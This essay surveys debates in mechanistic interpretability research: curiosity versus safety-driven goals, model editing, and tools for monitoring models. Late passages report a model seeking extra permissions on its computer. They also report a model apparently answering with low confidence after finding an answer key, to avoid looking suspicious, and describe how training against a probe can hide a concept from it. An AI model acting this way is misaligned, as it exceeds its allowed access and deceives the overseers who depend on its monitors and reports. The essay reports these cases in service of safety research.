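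In one project the team supervised, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando used autoencoders to study why models make things up. They found features that seemed to respond to a person or thing only if the model knew facts about it, and others that seemed to respond only if it didn't. By changing the activity of these features, they could make the model invent an answer instead of saying it didn't know, or claim not to know something simple. They came up with this test only after finding the features. The team thinks the project mattered more as evidence that autoencoders are good for exploration, while a biologist would probably care more about what it revealed about invented answers.

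Another pair, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model could backtrack fairly well too. They guessed that it had the skill but didn't use it at the right times. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model to signal when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The project began with curiosity, and its result could please both a scientist and a safety researcher.

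These rules exclude many of the things the pitch invites researchers to study. The team extends Nanda's warning about toy networks to GPT-2 Small, and accepts projects on either only if they have a convincing North Star and proxy task. A mathematician who wanted to study the geometry of superposition would have to justify the work in those terms, and might not care to.

Lindsey's group at Anthropic works more freely. It finds objective tasks helpful at the end of a project but less so along the way. In one project, the researchers started by asking "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays, and spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. They found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to represent the character, and only then asked whether strengthening it could make the model harder to manipulate. The DeepMind team thinks this freedom makes sense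 for people with excellent judgement and early access to new commercial models, where almost any search may find something. It doubts that many of its readers are in that position. If so, some of the people freest to follow their curiosity work inside AI companies. A scientist who had heard that anyone can make discoveries on a small model would not expect this.

The team also expects the field to have too much curiosity-driven research, because so many researchers find it appealing. If so, a successful natural-science pitch could make the imbalance worse. But the team admits that it is hard to tell how crowded full reverse engineering is, and its members disagree about how much open-ended research to support. It also says that North Stars are probably less relevant to someone whose goal is to understand networks scientifically. The argument therefore applies mainly to safety researchers.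 It gives researchers driven by curiosity little reason to change what they work on, though the advice to check ideas against objective tests still applies to them.

### Venetian glass and the moons of Jupiter

David Bau answered the DeepMind post with *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), a talk at a mechanistic interpretability workshop that December. Bau, whose group edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, divides his laboratory's research into three areas. In the adversarial area, researchers look for gaps between a model's internal knowledge and its output, much as they would with a lie detector. In the empowerment area, they study how people can go on understanding the world when machines do more of the thinking, and whether people can learn from what AI has discovered. In the scientific area, they study what thinking, belief and meaning are.

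Bau considers empowerment the most important of these, but in the talk he defended science. By 1600, he said, glassmakers on the Venetian island of Murano had put a decorative art to practical use by making spectacles. A Dutch spectacle-maker sought a patent for a spyglass in 1608. The next year Galileo built his own from Murano glass and improved its magnification from three times to twenty. He showed Venice's senators ships fifty miles away, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, though there was no practical reason to, and saw moons circling Jupiter.

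Bau thinks AI has created a similar moment. People have long treated the human mind as the only example of rational thought, and now they have a second one they can take apart. He urges researchers to ask what thinking is even if the answer has no practical use.

A reader called Davi liked the message but objected that Galileo's curiosity wasn't idle. Galileo had long been wrestling with the great questions of his time, and he looked at the sky hoping to learn something about them. Bau agreed. He said he didn't mean people should spend all their days on "idle random musings", and he edited the published talk to add more background on Copernicus, who had argued that the Earth goes round the Sun.

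The concession brings Bau closer to the DeepMind team, since both now want a good question to guide curiosity. They still disagree about which questions qualify. A Venetian senator would have found "does the Earth move?" a poor guiding question, and "what is belief?" may be a poor one for a safety team with ten years to show results. Galileo's story also suggests how the two kinds of research can support each other. Spectacle-makers developed the lenses for paying customers, and Galileo earned a raise by showing that his telescope could spot distant ships, before he used it to find Jupiter's moons. A researcher at an AI company might build a tool for auditing models and then use it to study something else, if the company allows the time.

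### Could Newton have explained the point?

The DeepMind team often starts a project from a theory of change, an account of how the research would lead to the outcome the team wants. A commenter on the team's post objected that this approach steers people away from important science, because it's "nearly impossible to identify a theory of change" for the greatest breakthroughs in advance. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had developed the theories.

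The commenter is probably Richard Ngo. Others in the thread call him Richard, one recalls him arguing with "Eliezer" in late 2021, and Ngo took part in published discussions with Soares and Yudkowsky. He later distinguished scientific research from engineering. He thinks scientific research might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and, if it worked, would let people know in advance that a system was safe. He thinks engineering can also reduce the danger, but only with some luck.

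Newton and Darwin are famous because their curiosity led to major discoveries, so their examples don't show how often that happens. Someone who funded every absorbing question in 1680 would also have funded a lot of alchemy, including Newton's. One commenter in the thread said that the vast majority of progress comes from small practical steps. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce more of the rare, very large successes, and wants part of the field to pursue it. The examples therefore support letting some researchers work without a theory of change, but they don't show how many.

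Another reply, which poses more of a problem for the natural-science pitch, suggested that curiosity had driven much of the AI progress people now worry about, so following curiosity could do harm. Richard answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thought, and that the field set that goal aside when it began pursuing better scores with ever larger networks. He admitted that it is easy to make history fit such a theory.

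### Why some still want the whole explanation

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which appeared a few days after the DeepMind post, makes the best case for continuing to aim at full reverse engineering. Its author, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team who was giving a personal opinion, compares partial methods to debugging with print statements. Each statement provides a little information, and together they may be misleading. A debugger, which shows what the program is doing, can expose several false assumptions at once. The essay also argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working when the model changes if people know why it works, and that otherwise they can't tell when it will stop working.

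A commenter added that practical methods tend to become less useful as people rely on them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, an outsider's overview of the field, explains how this can happen. Suppose a probe detects thoughts about cats from one direction in a model's activity, and developers penalise activity in that direction during training. If thinking about cats still helps the model earn rewards, training may move the concept to another direction, where the probe can't detect it.

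The overview also describes a case from Anthropic's examination of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. When the model took overly aggressive actions, such as trying to gain extra permissions on its computer, features for security risks and unsafe code were active. Blocking these features, which seems an obvious remedy, made the model more aggressive because the features had been contributing to thoughts about why it should hold back. Researchers who had understood the whole mechanism could have predicted this.

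The ambitious programme has made measurable progress. According to the OpenAI researcher's essay, a 2022 study explained one simple behaviour using more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in all, and left the MLP layers unexplained. The newer method explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the result in a day. But the newer method trains new models to have few connections, so the comparison is partly between an ordinary model and one designed to be easier to understand. The researcher hopes to build an interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, and use the lessons from it to tackle GPT-2.

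The essay says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of understanding, and it sees this as plenty of room to improve, though a skeptic could conclude that the goal is out of reach. One commenter argued that it is, because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person could hold. Answering even one question with certainty would mean ruling out hidden structure elsewhere that changes the answer. Experiments are also harder to interpret because when a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts may compensate.

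The same commenter still wanted people to pursue most of the ambitious projects, and the essay concedes that full understanding may be impossible. The case is a convincing reason for some people to keep trying. For someone who joined for the science, this is also the programme where the work that satisfies curiosity is still nearly the same as the work that helps safety, though even here the essay calls for researchers to agree on measures of understanding and improve their scores.

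### The Eiffel Tower by two standards

Bau considers his group's Eiffel Tower research part of the scientific view. The edited model gave directions to Rome, but it also said Obama was born there. Nanda told Wiblin that this error suggests the old record was still in place.

The made-up scores in the table show why the Obama question can distinguish replacing a record from drowning it out. The model gives the answer with the highest score.

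| Prompt | Before the edit | If the edit replaced the record | If the edit added a louder one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the Eiffel Tower? | Paris 5 | Rome 5 | Rome 20, Paris 5 |
| I love the Eiffel Tower. Where was Obama born? | Honolulu 8, Paris 5 | Honolulu 8, Rome 5 | Rome 20, Honolulu 8, Paris 5 |
| Where is the Eiffel Tower, once someone cancels the edit's signal for Rome? | Paris 5 | No stored answer | Paris 5 |

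The research did well by the scientific standard. The claim that the edit changes a fact the model uses in later reasoning held up when tested with the question about directions. If the edit had replaced the old record, the model should have answered "Honolulu", but it didn't. That failed prediction is also a discovery, because it shows that a strong enough memory can interfere with an unrelated question. A scientist would want to know where the Paris record is and whether other models store facts the same way.

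Whether a pragmatic researcher would pursue this finding depends on their North Star. If the goal is to release a model that knows nothing about bioweapons, a sensible proxy task is testing whether someone with full control of the model can recover a fact after researchers have tried to remove it. An edit that only adds a stronger record fails this test, as the bottom row of the table shows. A pragmatic researcher would then compare the edit with simpler methods, such as leaving the dangerous material out of the training data, and would probably drop the edit. With a different North Star, such as learning what a model believes, the same finding might be worth pursuing.

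A recruit who wants to spend a year on the Paris record could reasonably do so in a laboratory like Bau's. On a team like Nanda's, the recruit would have about two weeks to show signs of progress, and would do better to ask whether a model still stores a fact it no longer outputs. Answering that would take much of the same investigation, and a developer could use the answer. But once the team had a reliable test for such facts, it would have little reason to find out how the record works.

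### Research and employers in 2026

By mid-2026, neither approach had displaced the other. Posts that link to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* include a January challenge about still-unexplained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, and a June report on a workshop about using statistical physics for ambitious interpretability. The posts show continued interest in this work, but not how many people were funded to do it.

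Employers' practical aims are easier to see. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* presents interpretability as the key to steering how models learn during training, and the company is developing the science and technology to do it. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic examined Mythos with linear probes, sparse autoencoders and a newer tool called an activation verbalizer, a second model trained to describe the first model's activations in plain English. When Mythos came across an answer key by accident, the verbalizer's description suggested that Mythos had chosen to give the correct answer with low confidence because high confidence would look suspicious.

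A safety team wants that sort of warning, but the verbalizer is itself a network that nobody understands, and its descriptions can be guesses. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that such a tool may invent the thoughts people are trying to monitor, and that "usefulness is not the same as understanding". Checking the verbalizer's descriptions would give a curious researcher plenty to do. But if they proved reliable, an employer might see less need to pay someone to work out which neurons had produced the thought.
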